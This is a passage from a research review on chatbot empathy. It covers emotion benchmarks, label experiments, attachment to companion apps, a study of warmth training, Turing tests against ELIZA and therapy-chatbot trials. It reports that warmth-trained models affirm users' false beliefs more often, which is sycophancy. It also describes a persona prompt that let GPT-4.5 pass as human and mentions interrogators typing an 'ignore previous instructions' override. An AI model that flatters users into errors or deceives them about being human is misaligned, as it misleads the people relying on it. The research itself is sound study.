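where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64 percent of the time. FACET also counts how clearly a model wins, so its ratings don't convert neatly into wins. In Chinese, GPT-5 is 427 points behind Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. The formula would give GPT-5 about 8 percent of the wins, but it actually won 35 percent of the comparisons that had a winner.

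| Model | Fixed answers, English (%) | Replies, English (rating) | Fixed answers, Chinese (%) | Replies, Chinese (rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4 | 1,041 | 64.3 | 1,088 |
| GPT-5 | 53.8 | 949 | 63.0 | 825 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4 | 1,079 | 57.6 | 994 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 49.7 | 1,080 | 54.2 | 1,252 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.9 | 1,263 | 51.8 | 1,214 |

GPT-5 came second of nine models on questions with fixed answers in both languages, but its replies ranked eighth in English and last in Chinese. For example, in one Chinese item, a woman cooks a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary, and her husband comes home late without a gift, although he recently reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao recognised that she was hurt because he had remembered someone else's occasion and forgotten hers. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved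 on to communication techniques and a list of solutions. Replies also got lower ratings when they used stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel", which are not much better than ELIZA's "I am sorry to hear".

GPT-5's low rank depends partly on the marking criteria, which psychologists wrote with counselling in mind. They favour short replies and open-ended questions, and they penalise lists. A user who wanted practical help might well prefer GPT-5. In English, it came second at helping users cope with their emotions, one of the five qualities the judge compared, but last at matching their tone.

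The judge seems adequate. Its agreement with three psychologists on a sample of 75 questions was between 0.66 and 0.77 for four of the qualities, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For natural expression it was 0.57, which was still better than the other candidate judges. Gemini also judged its own replies, but it ranked only seventh in English, so any bias towards itself appears small. A bigger limitation is that each "conversation" is a single reply to a single message.

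Every model did poorly on hidden emotions, where the speaker's words don't match their feelings, as in the angry wife's remark. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best English score, 38 percent, and GPT-5 scored 32. Both scored about 60 on emotions that speakers expressed openly. In one example of a typical mistake, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature without saying why, and the junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models mistook this polite resistance for hurt and labelled it "grievance", when the answer was "aversion" or "dissatisfaction".

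The 38 percent score looks worse than it is because only an exact match counts, and the 62 labels include some as close as "annoyance", "irritability", "anger", "resentment" and "frustration". A third of the hidden-emotion items also require more than one label. There are no human scores for comparison, and ordinary readers might find the items hard too. But models score at least 20 points higher on items with openly expressed emotions, which use the same labels and marking. This suggests that models have trouble with what people leave unsaid. The best hidden-emotion score was higher in Chinese, at 58 percent, perhaps partly because the researchers chose the labels for their relevance to Chinese.

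The models differed most in recognising a crisis. The task is to rate a case on a five-level scale of suicide risk, weighing warning signs against signs of safety. In English, scores ran from 42 percent for Qwen3 235B to 72 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models tended to overestimate the danger when the signs conflicted. For example, several rated a user as being at raised risk when he or she complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday. Overestimating is the safer mistake, but a crisis response may put off someone who only wanted to grumble.

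### Predicting which reply a person prefers

In FACET, psychologists decided what counted as a good reply, whereas in AttuneBench the person having the conversation decided. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with older models such as GPT-4o, on topics including debt, pets and breakups. Most conversations lasted five or six exchanges.

Afterwards, the participants reviewed each exchange, marking shifts in their mood and answering yes-or-no questions about what the model had done and what they would have preferred. The model used those answers to write a second reply, and the participants wrote a third, drawing on the other two if they wished. They then compared the three replies in pairs.

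Lubrano and colleagues then gave the conversations to eleven newer models, one exchange at a time, and asked them to rank the three replies as the participant would. Claude Opus 4.7 did best. It ordered 65 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Opus 4.6 got 64 percent and GPT-5.5 got 54 percent.

A second measure, Kendall's tau, compares the whole order. Three replies make three pairs, so

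τ = (C − D) / 3

where C is the number of pairs that the model puts in the same order as the participant and D is the number it puts in the opposite order. Suppose a participant likes her own reply best, the second reply next and the original least.

| Model's order, best to worst | C | D | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own, second, original | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second, own, original | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Second, original, own | 1 | 2 | −1/3 |
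| Original, second, own | 0 | 3 | −1 |

Guessing would average 0. Opus 4.7 averaged 0.34, but five of the eleven models had negative averages, meaning their rankings tended to go against the participants' choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−0.03) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.02) did about as well as guessing, while GPT-5.4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Grok 4 scored between −0.12 and −0.14. A lack of information about the participant can't consistently put a model below zero, so a model that scores there must be using some criterion that conflicts with the participant's preferences. Perhaps these models favour polished text, while participants prefer the plainer reply they wrote themselves, but the study doesn't test this.

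Since participants wrote one of the three replies, the task may partly measure whether a model can spot the human one. People also find the task hard. Three people tried it on seven of the conversations and got 50, 63 and 72 percent of the pairs right. One of them had been the original participant in one conversation and, weeks later, matched only 60 percent of their own earlier choices. If people are that inconsistent, no model could get close to 100 percent, and a score of 65 percent looks fairly respectable.

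A model that was good at one part of AttuneBench was often poor at another. Opus 4.7 was the best at ranking replies but the worst at answering yes-or-no questions about what the participant wanted, scoring 77 percent against Mistral Large's 83. No model was good at naming the participants' emotions. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards correct labels and penalises wrong ones, the best model scored 0.14. The three people in the small trial also did poorly, scoring between 0.17 and 0.19. The labels included similar emotions such as "nervous" and "jittery".

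The results could easily reflect a few individuals, because there were only eleven participants and three of them supplied 128 of the 200 conversations. The finding about the Opus models seems fairly safe, because one of the two came first at predicting preferences for seven of the eleven participants. There is less support for the finding that models were worse at tracking the emotions of people with a mental health diagnosis, because only five participants had one. Still, the gap was large (0.20 against 0.31 on a measure that gives credit for near misses) and appeared with all eleven models. This finding deserves a larger study, since a support chatbot would have many users with a diagnosis.

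### Staying firm with an angry user

In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to measure how a model's reply affects the user's mood, which neither FACET nor AttuneBench does. The user is simulated by the language model Qwen3-Max, and the 213 test scenarios are of four types. In Support, something bad has happened to the user. In Repair, the model has made a mistake and must win back the user's trust. In Charm, the model starts the conversation and tries to build rapport. In Defense, the user pressures the model to do something it shouldn't, and the model has to refuse while calming the user down.

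After each reply, the simulator updates two numbers between 0 and 100, one for the user's negative emotion and one for the relationship with the model. Each scenario defines a starting value, a success value and a failure value for both. With x for the final value, the score for each number is

- (x − start) / (success − start) if the user's state has improved
- −(x − start) / (failure − start) if it has got worse

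The result is 0 at the start, 1 at success and −1 at failure, and the final score is the average of the two, multiplied here by 100.

Suppose a customer demands a refund that the rules don't allow. His anger starts at 75, with success at 30 and failure at 95. It ends at 80, which is 5 of the 20 points towards failure, so it scores −0.25. The relationship starts at 20, with success at 50 and failure at 0. It ends at 23, which is 3 of the 30 points towards success, so it scores 0.1. The average is −0.075, which is multiplied by 100 to give the model a score of −7.5.

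| Model | Support | Charm | Repair | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.5 | 43.8 | 17.9 | −14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.0 | 41.5 | 14.5 | −9.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.3 | 31.3 | 18.6 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | −43.3 | 14.6 | −35.9 | −21.4 |

All 15 models scored below zero on Defense, meaning the user ended up in a worse state than at the start. Zhu and colleagues found that some models refused rigidly, with little comfort or explanation, while others wrote long, polite replies that never addressed the user's concern. A rule-based bot could keep refusing indefinitely, but it would probably be no better at calming users. The researchers suggest that ordinary training teaches models to be warm and encouraging, which is most of what Support and Charm require.

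The scoring exaggerates small setbacks in Defense because the user is already angry at the start, which puts the starting point much closer to failure than to success. In the refund example, a five-point rise in anger lowered the score by 0.25, but a five-point fall would have raised it by only 0.11. This can't fully explain the Defense results, because users in Repair also start out angry and distrustful, and 14 of the 15 models scored above zero there.

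More seriously, the formula has no term for whether the model held firm. A model that gave the customer his refund might please him and score well, unless the simulator reacted badly to its giving in, while a good refusal can leave a person annoyed. The Defense scores show how well models calm an angry user, but are weaker evidence of how well they keep to their limits.

### Simulated users and LLM judges

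A simulated user may not react as a person would. Zhu and colleagues checked this by repeating the test with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the simulator instead of Qwen3-Max, and found that both models ranked higher when they simulated the user themselves. With the change of simulator, Qwen3-Max fell from third to eleventh and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from tenth to second. With those models left out, the two rankings were very similar (a correlation of 0.93).

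The researchers also collected more than 4,000 judgments from people who talked to two unnamed models in the same scenario and chose the better one. The ranking from these judgments correlated at 0.82 with the Qwen3-Max simulator's ranking and 0.70 with the DeepSeek simulator's, so the simulators get the broad order right. But people ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first and Gemini 3 Flash second, while neither simulator ranked Flash above eighth. People seemed to like how the Gemini models placed themselves on the user's side, with phrases such as "let's figure this out together". Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both simulators ranked first, came fourth with people, perhaps because it talked more like an outside helper.

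Judges can also miss differences between models. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, ran 3,400 conversations between 17 models and simulated users. The leading models were statistically indistinguishable on the subjective qualities that LLM judges rated, but differed by a factor of up to nine on an objective measure of how well they tracked what the user wanted. All the leading models now have a pleasant tone, so a judge who mainly notices tone will rate them similarly.

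### Training for better replies

Developers can raise a model's scores by training it on simulated conversations. Zhu and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 8B for each reply that improved the simulated user's state, as well as for the final result. Its overall score rose from −22.4 to 22.4, and its Defense score rose just above zero, to 0.2. After the same training, the larger Qwen3 32B scored 28.7 overall with the simulator it had trained on, higher than any of the commercial models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the user, it scored 18.9, below the 24.0 of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the improvement evidently came from adapting to the simulator used in training.

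Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, used a similar method, and their results again show that knowing about emotions is separate from replying well. Training raised Qwen3 32B's score from 68.9 to 84.2 on a test of long supportive conversations with a simulated user, but only from 74.0 to 75.7 on EQ-Bench and from 56.5 to 58.2 on EmoBench, a set of questions about emotional situations. The model presumably had most of the knowledge before training but had not been using it.

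Newer models don't reliably do better. In AttuneBench, Opus 4.7 was statistically no better than Opus 4.6 at predicting what participants preferred, though GPT-5.5 scored 54 percent, up from 47 for GPT-5.4. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and their successors may score higher.

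## Why people feel understood by a chatbot

Perceived empathy is how much a person feels understood or cared for, whatever produced the reply. It describes the recipient's experience, so it can differ from the skill that tests of emotional intelligence measure. A woman whose friend mistakes her anger for tiredness may still feel cared for because the friend asked. The ELIZA effect is a more extreme case, since ELIZA had no grasp of feelings.

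Researchers usually measure perceived empathy by having people rate replies. The wording of a reply can affect its rating, and so can the reader's belief about who wrote it.

### The effect of the words

For *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht wrote ten short accounts of personal experiences, five good and five bad. They collected replies from GPT-4 and from people, then asked others to rate how compassionate each reply was from 1 to 5. In their third experiment, the human replies came from trained volunteers on a Toronto crisis line. Raters who didn't know who had written each reply scored GPT-4's replies 0.83 points higher than the volunteers'. GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

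Other researchers nearly always get the same result. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which all 19 comparisons favoured AI, by about half a standard deviation on average, and a medical review in which 13 of 15 studies did. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), 431 people judged replies to victims of verbal harassment and rated the language models' replies above those of both experts and non-experts. The models' lead was largest, at about one standard deviation, for suggesting things to do. The experts were rated no better than the non-experts on that measure and slightly worse at validating feelings.

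These comparisons are a little unfair to people. Crisis volunteers train to talk on the telephone, where they can ask questions and hear a voice, but here they had to write one message to an imaginary stranger. Also, none of these experiments compares a chatbot with a close friend.

To find out what raters like, Gueorguieva and colleagues labelled the phrases in replies to Reddit posts with ten "tactics", including paraphrasing, validation and advice. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 answered 101 posts, and so did paid writers with a background in psychology. About nine in ten of the models' replies contained this sequence:

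X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

X stands for an expression of the reply writer's feeling, P for a paraphrase of the post, V for validation, E for encouragement, A for advice and I for information. A question mark marks an optional item, and a plus sign means one or more of the bracketed items, in any order. This invented reply fits the pattern: "I'm so sorry (X). You've been doing two jobs since March (P), and anyone would be worn out (V). You'll get through this (E). Try asking your manager when it will end (A)."

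The sequence also appeared in 61 percent of the human replies, but people's replies varied more. For example, 17 percent of the paid writers described a similar experience of their own, as did 68 percent of the ordinary Reddit users in a second study. The three models never did this. They paraphrased the post in at least 97 percent of their replies and seldom asked a question. ELIZA also paraphrased what users wrote, by swapping pronouns.

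Reply length doesn't explain these ratings, although longer replies can look more caring. All three models scored about 4.2 for empathy, compared with 3.7 for people, but GPT-4 Turbo's replies were on average as long as the human ones, and the other two models' were shorter.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Mark Thornton compares a model's comforting words to the "wisdom of the crowd". The average of many guesses is more accurate than most single guesses because the errors cancel out. A reply based on how thousands of people console one another likewise avoids the clumsy remarks any one of them might make, but it probably also lacks whatever is particular to one friend. Raters see such replies only a few times, while someone who confides in a chatbot every evening will see the same pattern hundreds of times and may tire of it.

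### The effect of the label

*AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports an experiment that separated the effect of a reply's words from the effect of its label. Participants described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply from Bing Chat or a person, with a true or false statement of who had written it. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but the AI label made them feel less heard. According to USC (2024), the researchers' university, the two effects were similar in size and essentially cancelled out.

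A second experiment makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had 641 people rate advice to a friend facing a breakup. Half of the texts came from people and half from GPT-4, and each participant saw a single label throughout (or none). These are the average ratings for overall quality, out of 5:

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
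|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 4.13 | 3.91 |

The effect of the words is the difference between the rows, which is 0.49 in one column and 0.39 in the other, or 0.44 on average. The effect of the label is the difference between the columns, 0.12 and 0.22, or 0.17 on average. If every label is true, the reader compares GPT-4's text at 3.91 with human text at 3.64. The difference of 0.27 follows from the two effects:

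AI's lead with true labels = effect of the words − effect of the label = 0.44 − 0.17 = 0.27

In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the two effects were about equal, so the lead disappeared. In the study by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, true labels cut GPT-4's lead over the crisis volunteers from 0.83 to 0.38. Festor and colleagues found no statistically significant label effect and concluded that wording matters much more than beliefs about the author.

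Differences in design may explain why the label mattered so little in Festor and colleagues' study. Their participants read advice about somebody else's relationship, while those in the Bing Chat experiment had just described their own troubles. Ovsyannikova's raters also judged other people's situations, but they saw a human reply and an AI reply together, which draws attention to the labels. Festor and colleagues also picked the most human-sounding texts from a larger collection. They dropped participants who couldn't recall the label, but the rest could remember the AI label without believing it.

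The best evidence that the label affects how empathic a reply seems comes from *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025). Across nine studies with 6,282 people, a language model wrote all the replies, and only the label varied. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds for a reply they believed was coming from either an AI or another participant. Those who believed a person wrote the reply rated it 0.34 standard deviations more empathic. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the experiment with 272 people and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average rating was 9.2 out of 10 with the human label and 8.5 with the AI label, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations.

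The label lowered some aspects of perceived empathy more than others. Zhao found that it clearly reduced how much the author seemed to share the participant's feelings and to care, but found no statistically clear difference in how much the author seemed to understand. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that replies emphasising shared feeling and care accounted for most of the effect. People apparently find it easier to believe that a machine understands their problem than that it cares. This fits the point in Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) that people see AI as unable to feel or care, which are the qualities that make support effective.

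People can rate a reply lower even if they suspect that AI only helped with it. Rubin and colleagues' participants did this with "human" replies, though Zhao's smaller sample showed no clear sign of it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labelled "human + AI" as no more empathic than advice labelled "AI", and both scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below advice labelled "human". People found the advice equally easy to understand whatever its label, so they weren't marking down everything about it. A doctor who admits to using a chatbot to make a letter kinder may therefore get little more credit for kindness than the chatbot would.

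### Choosing a person and rating the machine higher

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between a human reply and an AI reply, and were always told the truth about the source. In four studies, they chose the human 57 to 62 percent of the time, but they rated the AI replies as more empathic and said those replies made them feel more heard.

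The size of the AI's lead depended on who wrote the human replies. When undergraduate research assistants wrote them, the lead was about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. It fell to about 0.2 when the researchers used the selected writers and crisis volunteers from Ovsyannikova's study.

In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. In the fourth, 148 people each described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a person or ChatGPT would reply to each one. Within about a day, they could read a person's reply to one situation and ChatGPT's reply to another. They rated ChatGPT's replies 0.26 points higher, but they had chosen which situations to give it and may have kept the more painful ones for a person.

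One explanation for preferring sympathy from a human is that it takes effort, which shows that the recipient matters. Wenger and colleagues found that people felt more heard when they thought the writer had tried harder, especially if the writer was human. Yet they thought the AI had tried harder than the human writers. They may have been judging how much work such a reply would have taken a person.

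Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some participants in Rubin and colleagues' research would rather wait days or weeks for a human reply than get one from a chatbot immediately. But in Wenger and colleagues' first and fourth studies, about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time.

### The objection that it is only pretence

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT who has studied people's relationships with computers for decades, calls what chatbots offer "pretend empathy". Her objection can be put as an argument in five steps:

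1. To empathise with someone is to share her feelings, or at least to care about her.
2. A chatbot neither feels nor cares.
3. Its expressions of empathy are therefore a pretence.
4. Comfort that comes from a pretence is worth less than the same comfort from someone who cares.
5. People who get used to such comfort come to expect less of one another and lose practice at the harder work of human relationships, so it also does harm.

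In one reply, Ovsyannikova and colleagues question the first step by treating empathy as something that happens between two parties, not only inside one of them. Wenger and colleagues, two of whom have defended empathic AI in print, describe the other reply, which accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth. On this view, what counts is whether the person feels comforted, cared for and validated. A chatbot can make people feel this way at any hour without getting tired, including people who have nobody else to ask.

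The label experiments bear on the fourth step because they suggest that a machine can comfort people who know it isn't a person. Zhao's participants gave 8.5 out of 10 to replies they believed came from an AI, and Wenger and colleagues' participants felt more heard by a machine they had knowingly chosen. However, the same words seemed more empathic to people who thought a human had written them. Turkle could fairly argue that this difference is the value of being cared for, and that a chatbot can't honestly provide it.

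Ratings can't settle the fourth step, which concerns the value of comfort as well as how it feels. A man whose friends only pretend to like him may be as cheerful as a man with real friends, but few people would want to trade places with him. A defender of chatbots can reply that this man is deceived, while the user of a clearly labelled chatbot is not. The comparison is more troubling for a companion app that advertises a character who cares.

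The fifth step is a prediction that some defenders of AI empathy take seriously. Ovsyannikova and colleagues warn that relying on AI too much could make people demand unconditional support and could reinforce problematic behaviour. An experiment with a single reply can't test this, so the evidence has to come from people who use chatbots over longer periods.

### Attachment over weeks and months

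In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT tended to report more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less socialising with people. Turkle's fifth step predicts this, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonelier people may have talked more. A companion study of ChatGPT's ordinary traffic found that emotional conversations were rare overall and that a small group of users accounted for much of them.

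Users' strong feelings about a chatbot can become visible when a company changes it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, which some users took as a romantic rejection. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder than GPT-4o and less inclined to agree with users and flatter them.

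The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT one. Any unpopular update would bring complaints, so the wording is more informative than the totals. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20 percent on the Replika forum and 15 percent on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope". These are words in posts and not diagnoses, and people who post on a forum about a chatbot are probably more devoted to it than most users. De Freitas suspects that both the users' circumstances and the design of the apps play a part. (Some companion apps also press users to stay when they try to leave.)

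Whether such bonds deserve the name "attachment" depends on the definition. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. In classic attachment theory, a person

- wants to stay close to the attachment figure,
- turns to it for safety when distressed,
- uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and
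- feels distress at separation.

Addiction involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing despite harm. The reviewers found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies did not establish true attachment or a distinct addiction. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90 percent reported loneliness and 90 percent felt moderate to high social support from the app. This support might be ordinary companionship, and asking a chatbot for reassurance is not in itself a disorder.

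By the same standard, the Reddit posts are good evidence of distress at separation but much weaker evidence of the other three signs. The original records of the review's literature search no longer exist, the reviewers don't claim to have found every relevant study, and two of the 12 studies had not been peer reviewed. The studies also cover physical robots, scripted chatbots and language models, so the review's conclusion may not hold for any one of them. The review shows that researchers have not yet demonstrated attachment or addiction, but it does not rule them out.

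### Warmth and accuracy

Since people like warm replies, developers have a reason to train models to produce them. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this training makes models less accurate. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations more warmly without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o itself.

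Both the original and the warm models answered questions with known answers. The warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The original error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent, so these are large changes. (The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages and presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question.)

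An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes some of the replies. When asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat, the warm Llama 70B wrote that it was "so glad you reached out" and that many products can contain it. The Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study (2026) gives an example in which most models correctly reject the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack, while a warm one calls coughing "an interesting response".

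The researchers then added a sentence or two to the questions, such as a remark that the user was feeling down or a wrong guess at the answer. This changed the gap between the warm and original models:

| What the message contains besides the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
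| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap between the warm models and the originals the most, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. When a user wrote that she was feeling down and thought the Earth was flat, a warm model might sympathise and then agree with her. Overall, the warm models were about 40 percent more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. A warm style is therefore riskiest for users who are both unhappy and mistaken, and they may also be the users who want it most.

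Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B, the smallest of the five, scored lower on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Most importantly, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so extra training alone does not explain the errors.

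The likely cause is that models learn from human writing, and people who want to be kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting someone. A model that learns to write more like a close friend may pick up that habit. GPT-4o may also have introduced some errors when it rewrote the replies, since the researchers checked only a sample of 50 warm ones by hand.

These models date from 2024, and companies may now have better ways of training for warmth and accuracy together. Instructing two of the models to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training them to be. In an experiment described earlier, activation capping made models safer without an overall loss on a test of emotional intelligence, so making a model more reliable doesn't have to make it colder. But companies also have to keep their users happy, and the reaction to GPT-5 shows that some users will mourn a warmer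 model even when its replacement flatters them less.

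## Direct comparisons between older chatbots and language models

Most research on language models compares them with one another or with people. A few studies also include a rule-based chatbot, either in a game where people try to spot the machine or as a form of therapy. These studies are the most direct evidence on whether the two kinds of program affect people differently. The differences they found are smaller and less consistent than the programs' different mechanisms might suggest.

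### A Turing test that included ELIZA

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine. Both present themselves as human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. The interrogator chatted with a human and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The machine was GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B or a version of ELIZA running the DOCTOR script.

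The basic prompt told the language models that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. It also gave them recent news and details of the game. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama received a longer prompt with the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o never received the persona.

A system's win rate is the percentage of games in which the interrogator took it for the human. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

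| System | Online workers (%) | Undergraduates (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 75.5 | 69.2 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 64.7 | 45.4 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 47.1 | 26.4 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42.1 | 27.7 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 27.4 | 18.3 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25.4 | 16.7 | 21 |

When prompted to play an introverted 19-year-old, GPT-4.5 beat the real person in nearly three games out of four. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so the result reflects a well-chosen prompt rather than the model's default behavior. The human witnesses were given no persona, and might have won more often with one.

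Interrogators mostly tested the witnesses' social skills. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful for identifying the machine, probably because the training text is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. But few tried this, and those who did may just have been better at the game.

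### Why GPT-4o scored no better than ELIZA

GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, and GPT-4.5 without the persona was not significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. The lack of a significant difference for GPT-4.5 may be partly due to the small number of games in each group. Over both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 in 50 of 141 games and ELIZA in 31 of 133. A simple test on the combined figures suggests that a gap this large would occur about 3 percent of the time if the two were equally convincing, so GPT-4.5 was probably somewhat more convincing than ELIZA even without the persona.

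GPT-4o's win rate was about the same as ELIZA's, even though GPT-4o can answer questions about a long chat history and explain why a message is sad, while ELIZA discards most of its input. The win rate must therefore measure something other than conversational ability. Jones and Bergen argue that it measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, or fails to fit the interrogator's idea of an AI. Many people who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it didn't behave like an AI. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." GPT-4o presumably lost because it sounded like the helpful assistant that people now expect.

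This also explains how a paragraph of persona instructions could double GPT-4.5's win rate. The instructions changed how the model wrote without adding to what it knew about people or emotions. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that requires.

Style was the most common reason interrogators gave for their verdicts, cited in 27 percent of games. Jones and Bergen doubt that tricks of style fully explain why a machine passes, since it has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. But if interrogators judge mainly by style, a model with a very typical human style could do this on style alone.

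ELIZA's low score is still a useful check on the experiment. A 50 percent win rate could mean that interrogators can't distinguish a machine from a person, or that they weren't paying attention. They identified the human in 77 percent of the games against ELIZA, so they could spot a weak imitation.

### What five minutes can't show

In the five-minute games, the typical conversation had eight messages of at most 300 characters each. That is at most 2,400 characters in total, which fits easily into any language model's context window. Each game was a single session, with little time for a fact to go out of date or a persona to drift. A high win rate is therefore almost no evidence of good long-run memory.

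The researchers later repeated the test with 205 online workers and 15-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games and Llama 56 percent, while ELIZA won 17 percent. In the earlier, shorter games with online workers, Llama had won 65 percent and ELIZA 27 percent. Longer conversations may help people spot a machine, but each of these drops is small enough to be due to chance. Comparing GPT-5's score with GPT-4.5's can't isolate the effect of longer games, because the model changed too.

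Fifteen minutes between strangers is short, and Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more. A week-long impersonation study is closer to how a con artist works. Experts might also be better at spotting the machine. Participants in the Turing test who knew about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than the others, but the researchers didn't recruit specialists. Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, cites a study in which therapists tried to tell transcripts of human therapy from those of chatbot therapy. They were right 53.9 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would be.

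### Pooled trials of therapy chatbots

People who use a therapy chatbot usually know that it is a program, so the question is whether it helps them. Du, Ren and colleagues, in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, published in December 2025, pooled 15 studies of depression and anxiety, nine of rule-based chatbots and six of language models. Their measure, Hedges' g, is roughly

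g = (average improvement with the chatbot − average improvement in the comparison group) / standard deviation

A g of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The interval in the table is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Symptom and type of chatbot | Studies | g | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, rule-based | 8 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.51 |
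| Depression, language model | 3 | 0.41 | −0.73 to 1.55 |
| Anxiety, rule-based | 8 | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.37 |
| Anxiety, language model | 5 | 0.71 | −0.33 to 1.76 |

Only the effect of rule-based chatbots on depression is statistically significant; the other intervals all include zero. This doesn't show that language models are ineffective, because their estimated effect is larger for both symptoms and their intervals are wide enough to include both serious harm and a very large benefit.

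The main reason for the wide interval on depression is that there were only three studies. An interval is built as

interval = estimate ± multiplier × standard error

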